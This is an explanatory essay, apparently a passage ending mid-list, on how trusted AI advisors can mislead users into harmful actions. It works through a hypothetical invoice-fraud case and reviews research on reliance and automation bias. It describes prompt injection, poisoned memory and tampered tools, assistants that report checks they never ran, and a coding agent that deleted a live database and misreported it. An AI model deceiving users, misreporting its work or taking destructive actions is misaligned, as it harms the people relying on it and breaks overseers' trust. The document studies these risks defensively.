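# Social Engineering Through Trusted AI Advisors and How Well Verification Procedures Resist It

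## How a trusted AI advisor can be used against the person it advises

Social engineering means getting a person to do something harmful by deceiving or pressuring them, without breaking the technology they use. Familiar examples are fake bank emails and phone calls from people posing as technicians. It can also work through an AI advisor, which is any AI system whose answers or recommendations a person uses to decide or act. Examples range from a chatbot that a nurse consults about a dose to an agent, a program that carries out tasks with software tools and sometimes asks its user for approval first. People who treat such a system as an expert may accept a harmful recommendation from it that they would refuse from a stranger. The advice may be a mistake, an attacker may have planted it, or the system may tend to mislead because of its makers' choices or its training. Organisations guard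 against bad requests with verification procedures, which are required steps that test a claim or request before anyone acts on it, but many of these steps depend on a person who is still willing to doubt what they are told.

### A payment to the wrong account

A hypothetical accounts clerk at a mid-sized manufacturer handles about sixty supplier invoices a day. An email arrives in the name of a supplier the company has paid for years, with an invoice for £48,000 and a note that the supplier has changed banks. The clerk asks the company's AI assistant, which can read the finance mailbox, the supplier records and the payment policy, whether the new bank details are valid. The assistant replies that it has verified them and that the payment meets policy.

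Company policy requires the clerk to phone the supplier about any such change. But the call is meant to verify the details, and the assistant has just reported doing that, so the clerk skips it. The clerk enters the new account number, writes "bank details verified" on the payment and passes it to a manager, who approves it along with a dozen others. Three weeks later, the real supplier phones to ask why it hasn't been paid.

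A check could have stopped the payment at seven points:

1. The email arrives. A standing rule could freeze every change of bank details for two days, whoever asks for it.
2. The assistant answers. Its designers could have let it report "verified" only when the payment system's log holds a completed lookup.
3. The clerk reads the answer. One more question, about what the assistant had compared with what, might have revealed that it compared the invoice with the email it came in.
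4. The clerk decides whether to phone. A call to the number already on file would reach someone who knows of no new bank.
5. The clerk edits the supplier record. The system could demand a second employee's confirmation.
6. The manager approves. She could look into the change herself instead of reading the clerk's note.
7. The bank sends the money. It could compare the supplier's name with the name on the account and refuse a mismatch.

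Security writers have described nearly the same fraud. In one scenario from *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of threats published by the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), an attacker causes a business assistant to replace a vendor's bank details with the attacker's own, and the user trusts the reply and sends the transfer. *Agentic Security* (2026), by Sotiropoulos, a co-lead of OWASP's work on agents, describes an assistant that calls a supplier payment safe because "policy requirements were verified". The assistant had relied on a false entry in its memory, and a finance operator approved the payment. Neither scenario names a company or a loss, so they illustrate how the fraud works but give no evidence of how often it succeeds.

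### How this differs from phishing

Some standard definitions of social engineering are too narrow to cover the clerk's case. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists several under *social engineering*. Two cover only tricking someone into revealing information, such as a password, and the clerk revealed nothing. A broader one, from NIST's digital identity guidelines, covers fraud committed "by associating with the individual to gain confidence and trust". This fits the outcome of the clerk's case better than the method. If a fraudster was behind the assistant's answer, he didn't have to win the clerk's confidence, because the assistant had already earned it over months of useful answers.

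*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) contrasts phishing with a newer attack it calls "agent-mediated deception". In phishing, a fraudster poses as a trusted sender, and the target has to judge a message they have reason to be wary of because it is unsolicited. In agent-mediated deception, the attacker first deceives the user's AI agent through its data, tools or memory, and the agent then passes the deception on to the user, who regards the agent as being on their side. Because the user started the exchange and handed over a task, as a manager would, they are thinking "Is this done?" rather than "Is this safe?"

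The clerk's case complicates this a little, because the clerk did ask whether the details were safe. But the clerk asked the assistant, and so relied on it for the check as well as the work. After it answered, the clerk only had to ask whether the job was finished. This is arguably worse than never asking, since the clerk now remembers having checked.

Much anti-phishing training is also of little use against this attack. Employees learn to look for odd sender addresses, bad spelling and false urgency, but the assistant's reply has none of these, and it appears in the company's software in answer to the clerk's question. The attack can overlap with phishing, though. In another of OWASP's scenarios, a compromised assistant tells its user to install a security update, and the link leads to an ordinary phishing site. Training about links would still help a user who thought to apply it there.

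### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the advisor will serve the person well. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) separates cognitive trust, a reasoned estimate of the system's ability, reliability and transparency, from affective trust, which comes from warmth and emotional bonds. Reliance is acting on the advice, and overreliance is acting on it when it is wrong. A person can trust an advisor without relying on it, or rely on it without trusting it. A clerk with sixty invoices to clear may think poorly of the assistant and still pay on its word, while a colleague who admires it may phone every supplier to check out of habit. Only reliance affects whether the company loses money, so researchers try to measure it from behaviour as well as from questionnaires.

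Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Li and colleagues attribute this bias in the use of agents to convenience, since the agent takes over mental effort that users would rather avoid. They add that fluent, confident answers make a system seem credible, and that a conversational style leads people to apply the social rules of trust that they use with each other. A clerk does not have to be foolish to be affected. When an assistant is right nearly every time, most checks find no error, so checking seems like wasted effort.

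### Three sources of harmful advice

The assistant's false answer could have come about in three quite different ways.

The assistant's false assurance could be an honest error. Language models sometimes produce credible false statements, and an assistant that finds the same account number in the invoice and the covering email may report that the number has been verified. Nobody intended this error, although a fraudster profits from it in the invented case.

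It could come from a compromised advisor, one whose output an outsider has altered, for example through the documents it reads. The best-known means is prompt injection, in which an AI system treats instructions hidden in the material it reads as commands. Practitioners put it first in OWASP's August 2026 list of risks for language-model applications, for the third year in a row, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) notes that recorded incidents are relatively few. Li and colleagues divide the possible points of attack by what users take for granted, namely that the agent is working from authentic information, that its memory is accurate, and that its tools do what they appear to do. In the clerk's case, the corresponding attacks would be a doctored email, a planted memory entry listing the new account as checked, and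 a lookup tool that returns a false match.

The advisor itself could also be built or disposed to manipulate. A vendor might design an assistant to steer customers towards its own payment service. Or training might have rewarded an assistant so strongly for finishing tasks that it reports checks it never ran. *AI Deception* (2025), a research survey, defines deception as inducing false beliefs to secure outcomes that benefit the system, and treats it as a risk that experiments have already demonstrated. It also argues that sufficiently capable systems with an incentive to deceive "inevitably" do so when circumstances trigger it. A finance department does not have to accept that claim to take the risk seriously, because deception is a real possibility. OWASP distinguishes this threat from hallucination because it arises from the system's reasoning and not just from random error, and describes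 the threat as being at an early stage.

In each case the clerk may see the same few lines of fluent, confident text, whether or not they are true. The evidence that would distinguish the cases (the email's hidden text, the memory entry, the missing lookup) doesn't appear in the answer, and a busy user seldom looks for it and often has no access to it. Asking for reasons may not help either, because a compromised or manipulative advisor can give a plausible explanation for a false claim.

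Specialists can disagree about how to classify an incident even when they know the facts. After a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database and misreported what had happened, OWASP's catalogue listed the case under supply chain attacks and attributed it to poor separation between test and live systems. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) listed it under rogue agents. SecureFlag, a security-training company, recommends tamper-evident logs of the user's request, the agent's recommendation and the exact action the user approved. These logs help investigators reconstruct what happened, but they don't help the clerk at the time of payment.

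The source still matters for which checks work, as the clerk's options show.

| Source of the false answer | What happened behind the screen | If the clerk asks the assistant again | If the clerk phones the number on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The assistant compared the invoice with its own covering email | It may correct itself or repeat the mistake | The supplier denies the change |
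| Compromised advisor | A planted memory entry lists the new account as checked | It probably repeats the answer, since the entry is still there | The supplier denies the change |
| Advisor disposed to manipulate | The assistant ran no check and reported one | It may offer a fuller and more convincing assurance | The supplier denies the change |

Honest errors occur more or less at random, and a second check will catch some of them. An attacker can choose the moment and prepare for the check, for instance by printing a false phone number on an invoice so that a clerk who calls to verify it reaches the attacker. A procedure that works well against honest errors may therefore do much worse against someone who has studied it.

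### What the person is led to do

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a taxonomy of threats to agents, lists recommendations, explanations and assurances as the ways a misleading agent can exploit its user's trust. The harm depends on what the user does next.

The user may approve an action that the agent then carries out. Many agents request this approval in an approval prompt, shown before they act. If the company's assistant had been able to make payments, the clerk might have seen the supplier's name, the amount and a button to approve the payment. The prompt is meant to be the safeguard, but the person answering it often has little information beyond what the agent has just given them.

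The user may instead carry out the harmful action personally, as the clerk did by changing the account number. The assistant in that example needs no power over payments, because the clerk has it. Removing the assistant's permissions would therefore not have prevented this loss, although it would prevent others.

Or the user may skip a check. This is the easiest of the three to overlook, because approvals and transfers are recorded with a time and a name, while a skipped phone call leaves no trace unless the procedure requires a record of it. An attacker may only need to get the clerk to skip the call, since every later step then proceeds as it would for an honest invoice.

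### OWASP's category

OWASP (2025) ranks "human-agent trust exploitation" (ASI09) ninth in its list of ten leading risks for AI agents. Sotiropoulos, who chaired the work, defines it on a slide marked as a release candidate as attackers exploiting people who trust an agent's output too much. The attackers obtain unsafe or fraudulent approvals through deception, emotional manipulation or "fake explainability", which means a made-up justification that makes users feel they understand the decision. OWASP's accompanying threat catalogue has a matching entry called "human manipulation". It describes attackers influencing users who do not realise they are being misled, and calls the method "social engineering through AI".

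Both wordings require an attacker. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which sorts 451 records of agent failures by OWASP's ten categories, uses a looser rule: the category applies when a person over-relies on "deceptive or incorrect" output and takes the consequential action. This rule includes honest errors, which makes it more useful for judging procedures, because the clerk cannot tell whether the answer on the screen is deceptive or just mistaken. It still requires a person to act. If a hijacked mail agent forwards confidential files on its own, nobody has persuaded the user, and OWASP has a separate category, agent goal hijack, for attackers who redirect an agent's objective.

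*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on one family of agents, extends the term differently, to agents that take high-risk actions without asking for confirmation. This is dangerous, but the user had no decision to get wrong. The dropped check, meanwhile, fits awkwardly under OWASP's definition, which refers to approvals.

OWASP's threat table lists four countermeasures to human manipulation: monitoring the agent's behaviour, restricting its tools, limiting its ability to print links, and filtering its replies with other software. All four act on the advisor. If they fail, the false answer reaches the clerk, and what happens next depends on the payment procedure.

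Two of the seven checks in the example, the follow-up question and the phone call, are left to the clerk, who has just been told that there is nothing to check. The manager bases her approval on a note that repeats the assistant's claim, so her approval is not a separate safeguard. The two-day freeze takes effect whatever the clerk believes, but it only adds a delay unless someone uses that time to call the supplier. If a second employee makes the call, the check is independent, meaning that it does not rely on the source, display or reasoning it tests. Even that call may fail if the assistant can edit supplier records, because an attacker may have changed the phone number on file as well. Assessing any procedure therefore requires finding out which of its checks depend on the judgment that the advisor has just influenced.

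## How reliance on an AI advisor forms and how it is measured

Psychologists and engineers were studying misplaced reliance on machines decades before people could ask a chatbot for advice. They mostly studied pilots, ships' crews and plant operators, whose machines failed by accident rather than because of an attack. Their theory still explains much of what happened to the accounts clerk, but it needs some additions to cover an advisor that talks and that an outsider may have altered.

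### What trust in a machine rests on

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley divided the ways people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse means relying on a machine too much, so that the operator monitors it badly or makes biased decisions. Disuse means neglecting a machine that would help, often because it has given too many false alarms. Abuse means that designers and managers automate a function without enough thought for how people will do the remaining work. The clerk's company arguably did this when it left the clerk to type in account numbers and vouch for a check the clerk had not made.

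Misuse depends partly on trust. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) tie trust to situations where the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. In their account, beliefs about a machine produce trust, trust produces an intention to rely on the machine, and the person acts on that intention if time and workload allow.

Trust in a machine rests on beliefs about its performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how it works and whether its methods suit the task) and its purpose (why its designers built it). The clerk had months of correct answers as evidence of performance, and perhaps a launch email describing the assistant's purpose. Such an email can matter, because Lee and See cite an experiment in which operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose trusted it highly from the start. The clerk knew almost nothing about the assistant's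 process. People fill such gaps by inference, and a long run of good answers suggests a sound method, even though the assistant may only have compared the invoice with the email it came in.

Trust in a machine is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Lee and See's example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills trusted automated controllers too little, so they rejected them and lost much of the benefit.

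Besides being calibrated on average, trust needs resolution, which means that a large change in the machine's ability should produce a large change in trust. It also needs specificity, which Lee and See divide into two kinds. Trust has high functional specificity when a person trusts each function according to how well the machine performs it. If a clerk trusts the assistant with bank details because it sorts the mailbox well, that trust has low functional specificity. Trust has high temporal specificity when it follows the machine's ability from moment to moment, and low temporal specificity when it reflects only the long-run average. An attacker can exploit low temporal specificity, as when a clerk trusts the assistant today because it was right all spring.

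### What conversation adds

A language model offers many more of the signals people use to judge one another than an autopilot does. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point to follow-up questions and expressions of empathy, which affect how competent and trustworthy a model seems. Models also mimic experts by using citations, orderly answers and assertive phrasing, and they tend to agree with what the user already believes. Users interpret even a plain statement as confident when it lacks a hedge such as "probably". The people who rate answers during training often prefer confident-sounding ones whether or not they are correct, so training may make the problem worse.

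In Lee and See's terms, a well-organised answer looks like evidence of good performance and process, and a friendly one looks like evidence of good purpose. Strictly, both are evidence only that the model writes well. A model that can discuss anything also weakens the functional specificity of users' trust, because it can give them what Ibrahim and colleagues call an illusion of universal competence. An attacker who compromises the assistant gains this trust without having to build it.

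### Why a good record helps an attacker

Suppose that the clerk's assistant is right about 99 of every 100 changes of bank details. A call to a supplier takes ten minutes, and the clerk's time costs £20 an hour, so 100 calls cost about £333 and uncover one mistake. If an honest mistake costs £200 to put right, the calls cost more than they save. In general, a check that catches every error pays for itself when

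*p × L > c*

where *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *L* is the loss if nobody notices and *c* is the cost of the check. Here *p × L* is £2 and the call costs £3.33. A clerk who stops calling is being sensible, as far as honest errors go.

An attacker changes the calculation by choosing a high-value case, such as the £48,000 invoice, and making sure the money is hard to recover. For an invoice that large, the call is worth its cost even if only one change in 14,400 is an attack.

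The clerk can learn little about this from experience. After twenty calls, there is an 82% chance (0.99^20) that the clerk has found no mistakes. If the assistant were right 999 times in 1,000, the chance would be 98%. This record also comes from days when nobody was interfering, so it only measures the assistant's accuracy on ordinary invoices. The assistant's accuracy on an invoice that an attacker has prepared could be close to zero.

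A better advisor can therefore be more useful to an attacker who compromises it. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly argue that unintended errors become harder to detect as systems become more capable, because the output is more convincing. More capable models may also resist attackers better, which would help the clerk, but a record of correct answers in ordinary use does not measure that resistance.

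### Counting reliance in 100 decisions

To measure reliance, researchers usually have a person make a decision, show them the AI's advice, and let them decide again. The table below uses invented data to illustrate this method with 100 invoices that a clerk must pay or hold. The AI is right about only 80 of them, so the clerk encounters 20 errors. If it were right 99% of the time, the clerk would need to make 2,000 decisions to encounter that many.

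| Clerk's first judgment | Assistant's advice | Invoices | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 (switched) | 5 (did not switch) |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 (held firm) | 6 (gave way) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **79** | **21** |

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong advice that the person accepts:

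*overreliance rate = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice = (6 + 10) ÷ 20 = 80%*

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that use only the cases in which the advice could have changed a right answer or corrected a wrong one. Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right, and gives the share in which the person switched. Relative self-reliance covers the cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong, and gives the share in which the person held firm:

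*relative AI reliance = 15 ÷ (15 + 5) = 75%*

*relative self-reliance = 4 ÷ (4 + 6) = 40%*

The advice helps the clerk overall, raising the number of correct decisions from 70 to 79. But when the clerk is right at first and the assistant is wrong, the clerk switches to the assistant's answer more than half the time. Of the two measures, relative self-reliance better indicates resistance to a compromised advisor. Researchers still need to report both, because a change to the advice can raise one and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance.

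Two simpler measures can hide the problem because neither depends on whether the advice was correct. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gives formulas for both. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the system's, and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the system's answer. For the clerk, these are 91% and 70%.

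### Telling good advice from bad

A person can reduce overreliance just by becoming more suspicious of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates this general readiness to accept, called bias, from the ability to tell good advice from bad, called sensitivity. It needs two numbers. The hit rate *H* is the share of right advice that the person accepts, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of wrong advice that the person accepts. For the clerk, *H* is 75 ÷ 80, or 94%, and *F* is 16 ÷ 20, or 80%. The standard formulas are

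*sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

*bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]*

where *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. (This *c* has nothing to do with the cost of a check.) A *d′* of zero means that the person accepts wrong advice as readily as right advice, and a negative *c* means a leaning towards acceptance. The clerk's *d′* is about 0.7, which is poor, and *c* is about −1.2, a strong leaning.

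Now suppose that a warning makes the clerk warier, and the clerk accepts 64 of the 80 right answers and 11 of the 20 wrong ones. The overreliance rate drops from 80% to 55%, but *d′* is still about 0.7, so the warning has changed the clerk's bias without improving the clerk's ability to spot fraud. Right final decisions fall from 79 to 73 because the clerk now rejects sixteen right answers instead of five. The warning may still be worthwhile if paying a fraudster costs far more than holding an honest invoice.

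In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations did not measurably change how well people told right advice from wrong, because the effect on how often they followed advice was about the same whether the advice was right or wrong.

A skilled attacker can reduce sensitivity to zero, because a false answer may look exactly like a true one. The user can then tell them apart only with outside evidence, such as the supplier's reply on the phone.

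### Three rival views of appropriate reliance

Researchers have not agreed on what to count. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched two databases for work since 2018 and reduced 729 results to 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance from behaviour. They found three views of what it is:

- The traditional view, in ten studies, asks only whether people accept right advice and reject wrong advice.
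- The appropriateness view, in another ten, uses relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.
- The dominance view, in two, asks whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental.

The choice changes the results. In ten of the clerk's cases, both the clerk and the assistant were initially wrong. The traditional view counts these cases as overreliance, but the appropriateness view excludes them because the clerk might have made the same mistake without advice. Measured as the share of right judgments abandoned for wrong advice, the clerk's overreliance is 6 ÷ 10, or 60%, instead of 80%. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides the same six cases by all thirty initial disagreements, which gives 20%. Readers comparing overreliance rates between studies therefore need to check the denominators first.

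The studies may also represent people like the clerk poorly. Twenty of the 22 used novices, mostly paid crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. Most measured one-off interactions, so they show little about a user who has come to trust an assistant after months of good answers. Twenty asked participants for their own judgment before showing the advice, which makes it possible to calculate relative self-reliance. The clerk went to the assistant first and had no earlier answer to defend, so figures from such studies may overstate how well people who work that way resist wrong advice.

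Reliance is even harder to measure in chat. Ibrahim and colleagues note that an answer can be partly right, that users accept only some parts of an answer, and that a model can shape how someone frames a question long before they make a final decision. They suggest tracking reliance over a whole conversation and recording whether people open the sources.

### Why trust questionnaires predict behaviour poorly

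Asking people how much they trust an advisor is easier than watching what they do, but their answers only partly predict their behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), questionnaire scores correlated at 0.425 with participants' tendency to follow the AI's recommendations, so the scores accounted for about 18% (0.425²) of the variation between people in that tendency.

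Lee and See write that workload, self-confidence and the effort of using automation can each make people's reliance on it differ from their trust in it. They also describe results opposite to what people's attitudes would predict. In one experiment, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. In another, people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but neglected the automated aids more.

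Even a questionnaire that predicted reliance perfectly would not predict appropriate reliance, because a trust score is a single number for the whole system and good judgment means deciding which of its answers to rely on. Raees and Papangelis add that a person may trust a system highly because it agrees with them. A company that surveys its staff and finds moderate trust in the assistant has therefore learned little about who would phone the supplier to check.

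### Doubting, checking and relying

Behaviour can also mislead if researchers record only the final decision. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates skepticism, verification and reliance, which studies often conflate. Skepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Verification is checking it against another source, and the paper distinguishes attempted from successful verification. Someone can doubt an answer and still rely on it, or reject it without having found anything wrong.

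The clerk doubted the invoice but asked only the assistant about it. A colleague who paid it without any doubt would have lost the same £48,000, and both would get the same score in a study that measured only reliance. But the clerk needs someone more reliable to ask about a suspicious invoice, whereas the colleague needs a reason to suspect it in the first place.

There is little evidence on the steps before reliance. All 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine skepticism. Researchers often infer from lower reliance that people became more skeptical, without observing the skepticism.

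Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish two reasons a user might doubt an answer. The answer may seem implausible or contradict what the user knows, or it may belong to a category, such as medical guidance or policy provisions, that the user knows to treat with care however good the answer looks. The second reason matters more for attacks, because an attacker can make an answer about a change of bank details more convincing but can't easily change its subject. None of the studies they reviewed varied the category, so its effect on users' caution is still untested in this literature.

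### Is it rational to defer to a better advisor?

All these measures count accepting wrong advice as a failure, but a good policy can also lead to it occasionally. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out the track-record argument, which philosophers first made about human authorities. By this argument, if an advisor is right more often than you are, you do best to adopt its answer outright, because mixing in your own weaker judgment risks making you less accurate. A formal counterpart is the theorem by Dorst and colleagues, restated in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023), that someone with coherent estimates fully defers to a source on a question exactly when they expect the source to be at least as accurate about it as they are.

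A clerk has good reason to defer to an assistant that is more accurate than they are. Suppose the assistant is right 99% of the time, the clerk is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 10.8% of invoices, and a clerk who insists on their own view in those cases will be wrong eleven times out of twelve.

Even if fraudsters are behind two in every 100 changes and the assistant is wrong about all of those, the clerk is right in only about 22% of disagreements, so the assistant is still more likely to be right. But a phone call can settle the matter, and ten minutes is worth spending to avoid a one-in-five chance of losing £48,000. Even when the two agree, there is about one chance in 300 that both are wrong, so the call is still worth making for an invoice of that size. The track-record argument is sound about what to believe before checking, but it doesn't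 show that checking is a waste of time.

Lange rejects complete deference, arguing that AI systems show none of the hesitation that might reveal a struggling human expert and that their success makes them look infallible. He thinks people should defer by default to a system of proven reliability, but withhold or revisit that deference when the question lies outside the system's tested domain, the system shows signs of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system probably did not consider. He thinks few current systems would easily qualify for such deference.

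None of Lange's four conditions would have been apparent to the clerk. Bank details were part of the assistant's job, it had a good record, nobody had disagreed with it, and the clerk knew nothing that it did not. The supplier would have disagreed if somebody had asked. Lange's conditions help a user who already has a reason for doubt, and a careful attacker tries to avoid giving the user one.

### Is calibrated trust the right aim?

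Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to matching trust to reliability as a general aim. In their example, a hiker in fog asks an AI tool which of two paths to take. The tool correctly identifies the shorter path and recommends it. That path has no shelter, a storm breaks, and the hiker slips and is hurt. The hiker's trust was well calibrated to the tool's reliability about distance, but safety mattered more than distance in choosing a path.

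Benk and Sokol argue that calibration assumes that someone can determine the correct answer, that the system's reliability is a stable reference point, and that the goals and options are fixed. These assumptions fit what they call small-world problems, where people can list the possible states and outcomes, but fail in large-world problems such as the hiker's. Benk and Sokol accept that judging the decision process instead is difficult, since few people would call the hiker's choice a success. They also don't claim that trust is irrelevant.

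The objection is weaker for payments than for career advice or a complicated diagnosis, because a call can usually establish whether an account belongs to the supplier. But the assumption that the assistant's reliability is stable fails here if an attacker can change it overnight. A clerk whose trust was perfectly calibrated on Monday may then be badly wrong to trust the assistant just as much on Tuesday.

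Benk and Sokol's alternative is more useful to the clerk than their criticism. They point out that following an AI's recommendation is a form of delegation, which is only one of several strategies people can choose before a decision arises. Another is to adopt a rule, such as phoning the supplier about every change of bank details. Following that rule doesn't require estimating how reliable the assistant is that day. The clerk's company had such a rule, but the clerk still skipped the call. To hold up against a persuasive advisor, the rule must require the call regardless of what anyone believes it would reveal.

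## Experiments in which the AI advisor is mistaken

People may skip a verification step when an AI advisor's answer seems good enough. To measure how often people accept wrong answers this way, researchers give participants an advisor, make it wrong on some questions, and count the errors the participants catch.

An early example used a robot instead of a chatbot. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) simulated decisions about drone strikes. Participants watched eight images flash past, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. They then had to recall the marking on one of them and decide whether to fire a missile. After they first answered, the robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58.3% of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 people and 67.3% of the time in an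 online experiment with 423. Those disagreements cut accuracy from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online.

The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and the researchers had reminded participants that errors could kill children. But each image had appeared for only two-thirds of a second, and a participant with only a faint memory of it had some reason to listen to a second opinion. In the laboratory, participants who changed their first answer had been less sure of it (49 out of 100) than those who kept it (66).

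### Puzzles with a chatbot that is wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer but that people can solve by thinking a little longer. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p.

In three experiments, 1,372 people attempted seven puzzles each. Shaw and Nave preregistered all three, filing their hypotheses before collecting data. Most participants could choose to consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation.

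The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 people, a third of whom had no chatbot. Those without it solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct advice and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong advice. They opened the chat on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

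In signal detection terms, those two rates give a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 0.6 and a bias (*c*) of about −1.1. The sensitivity is low. Shown a right and a wrong answer side by side, people with a *d′* of 0.6 would pick the right one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The bias means that they leaned heavily towards accepting the chatbot's advice. With the same sensitivity and no bias, they would have accepted only 38% of the wrong advice, but also only 62% of the right advice.

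Other accounts of the work give 73.2% instead of 79.8%. Both figures are correct, but 79.8% comes from the first experiment alone, while 73.2% covers every time in all three experiments that someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. Participants adopted the wrong answer in 73.2% of these cases, rejected it and solved the puzzle in 19.7%, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in 7.1%. The pooled data include people whom Shaw and Nave paid for correct answers and told after each puzzle whether they were right, and these people rejected wrong advice more often.

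Many people reach these wrong answers without help, so neither figure measures how many people the chatbot misled. Participants working alone missed 54% of the puzzles, while those with a faulty chatbot missed 68.5%, about 14 points more. They consulted it on about half of these puzzles, so a rough estimate is 27 extra errors per 100 consultations, well below 80. Shaw and Nave didn't ask participants for an answer before showing the advice, so their data can't show how often people gave up a right answer.

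The chatbot also made people more confident. Their average confidence was 77.0% with it and 65.3% without it, and confidence didn't reliably fall when people received more wrong answers. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice. A participant one standard deviation above average on the trust questionnaire had about 3.5 times the odds of doing so than an average scorer had. People who scored high on a short intelligence test had much lower odds.

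### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In the second experiment, 228 of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, about half of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The table shows how often participants who opened the chat followed its advice, and the sensitivity and bias calculated from those rates.

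| Condition | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Bias (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, chatbot available | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.6 | −1.1 |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Experiment 3, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.3 | −1.0 |
| Experiment 3, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.2 | −0.8 |

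Hurried participants followed wrong advice slightly more often than right advice, but the difference between the timed and untimed groups was not statistically reliable. Time pressure lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on the one puzzle that each person had to do without the chatbot. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 71.3% when the advice was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. Hurried users with good advice still did far better than unhurried people working alone, which helps to explain why someone with sixty invoices to clear would keep asking an AI for advice.

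Together, pay and feedback raised the rejection rate for wrong advice from 20.0% to 42.3%. People also followed right advice a little more often, so they became better at telling the two apart. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found no such gain from adding explanations.

Participants given pay and feedback still did worse when the chatbot was wrong, solving 45.5% of those puzzles compared with 64.2% of the puzzles they did alone. That gap of about 19 points is larger than the 12-point gap in the group without pay or feedback. Motivated participants rejected more bad advice, but it lowered their accuracy more because they would have solved more of the puzzles unaided.

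Shaw and Nave introduced pay and feedback together, so their experiment can't show which one helped. The difference matters for the clerk, who has a strong incentive to pay the right supplier but hears about a mistake three weeks later, if at all.

### Film questions that the model got wrong

Following advice can be reasonable even when the advisor is wrong half the time. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles, averaged over right and wrong advice, compared with 46% for people working alone. Shaw and Nave agree that "cognitive surrender", their name for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny, is "not inherently irrational".

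In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tried to rule out sensible deference by choosing questions the advisor almost always got wrong. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the animal on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*. Few people write about such details online, so a language model trained on text tends to invent them. The advisor was Step 3.5 Flash, a StepFun model that was easy to embed in the survey.

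In five experiments with 3,132 people, participants answered six of these questions and could always decline. Declining is the nearest thing in this research to a clerk holding an invoice. The headline results come from different experiments:

- In a version with stored AI answers, access to advice cut the share of "I don't know" responses from 44% to 3%. In the other experiments without payment for accuracy, the share fell from between 17% and 36% to between 1% and 6%.
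- In the unpaid groups of three later experiments taken together, accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2%.
- In the one experiment that asked about confidence, the unpaid groups' average rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

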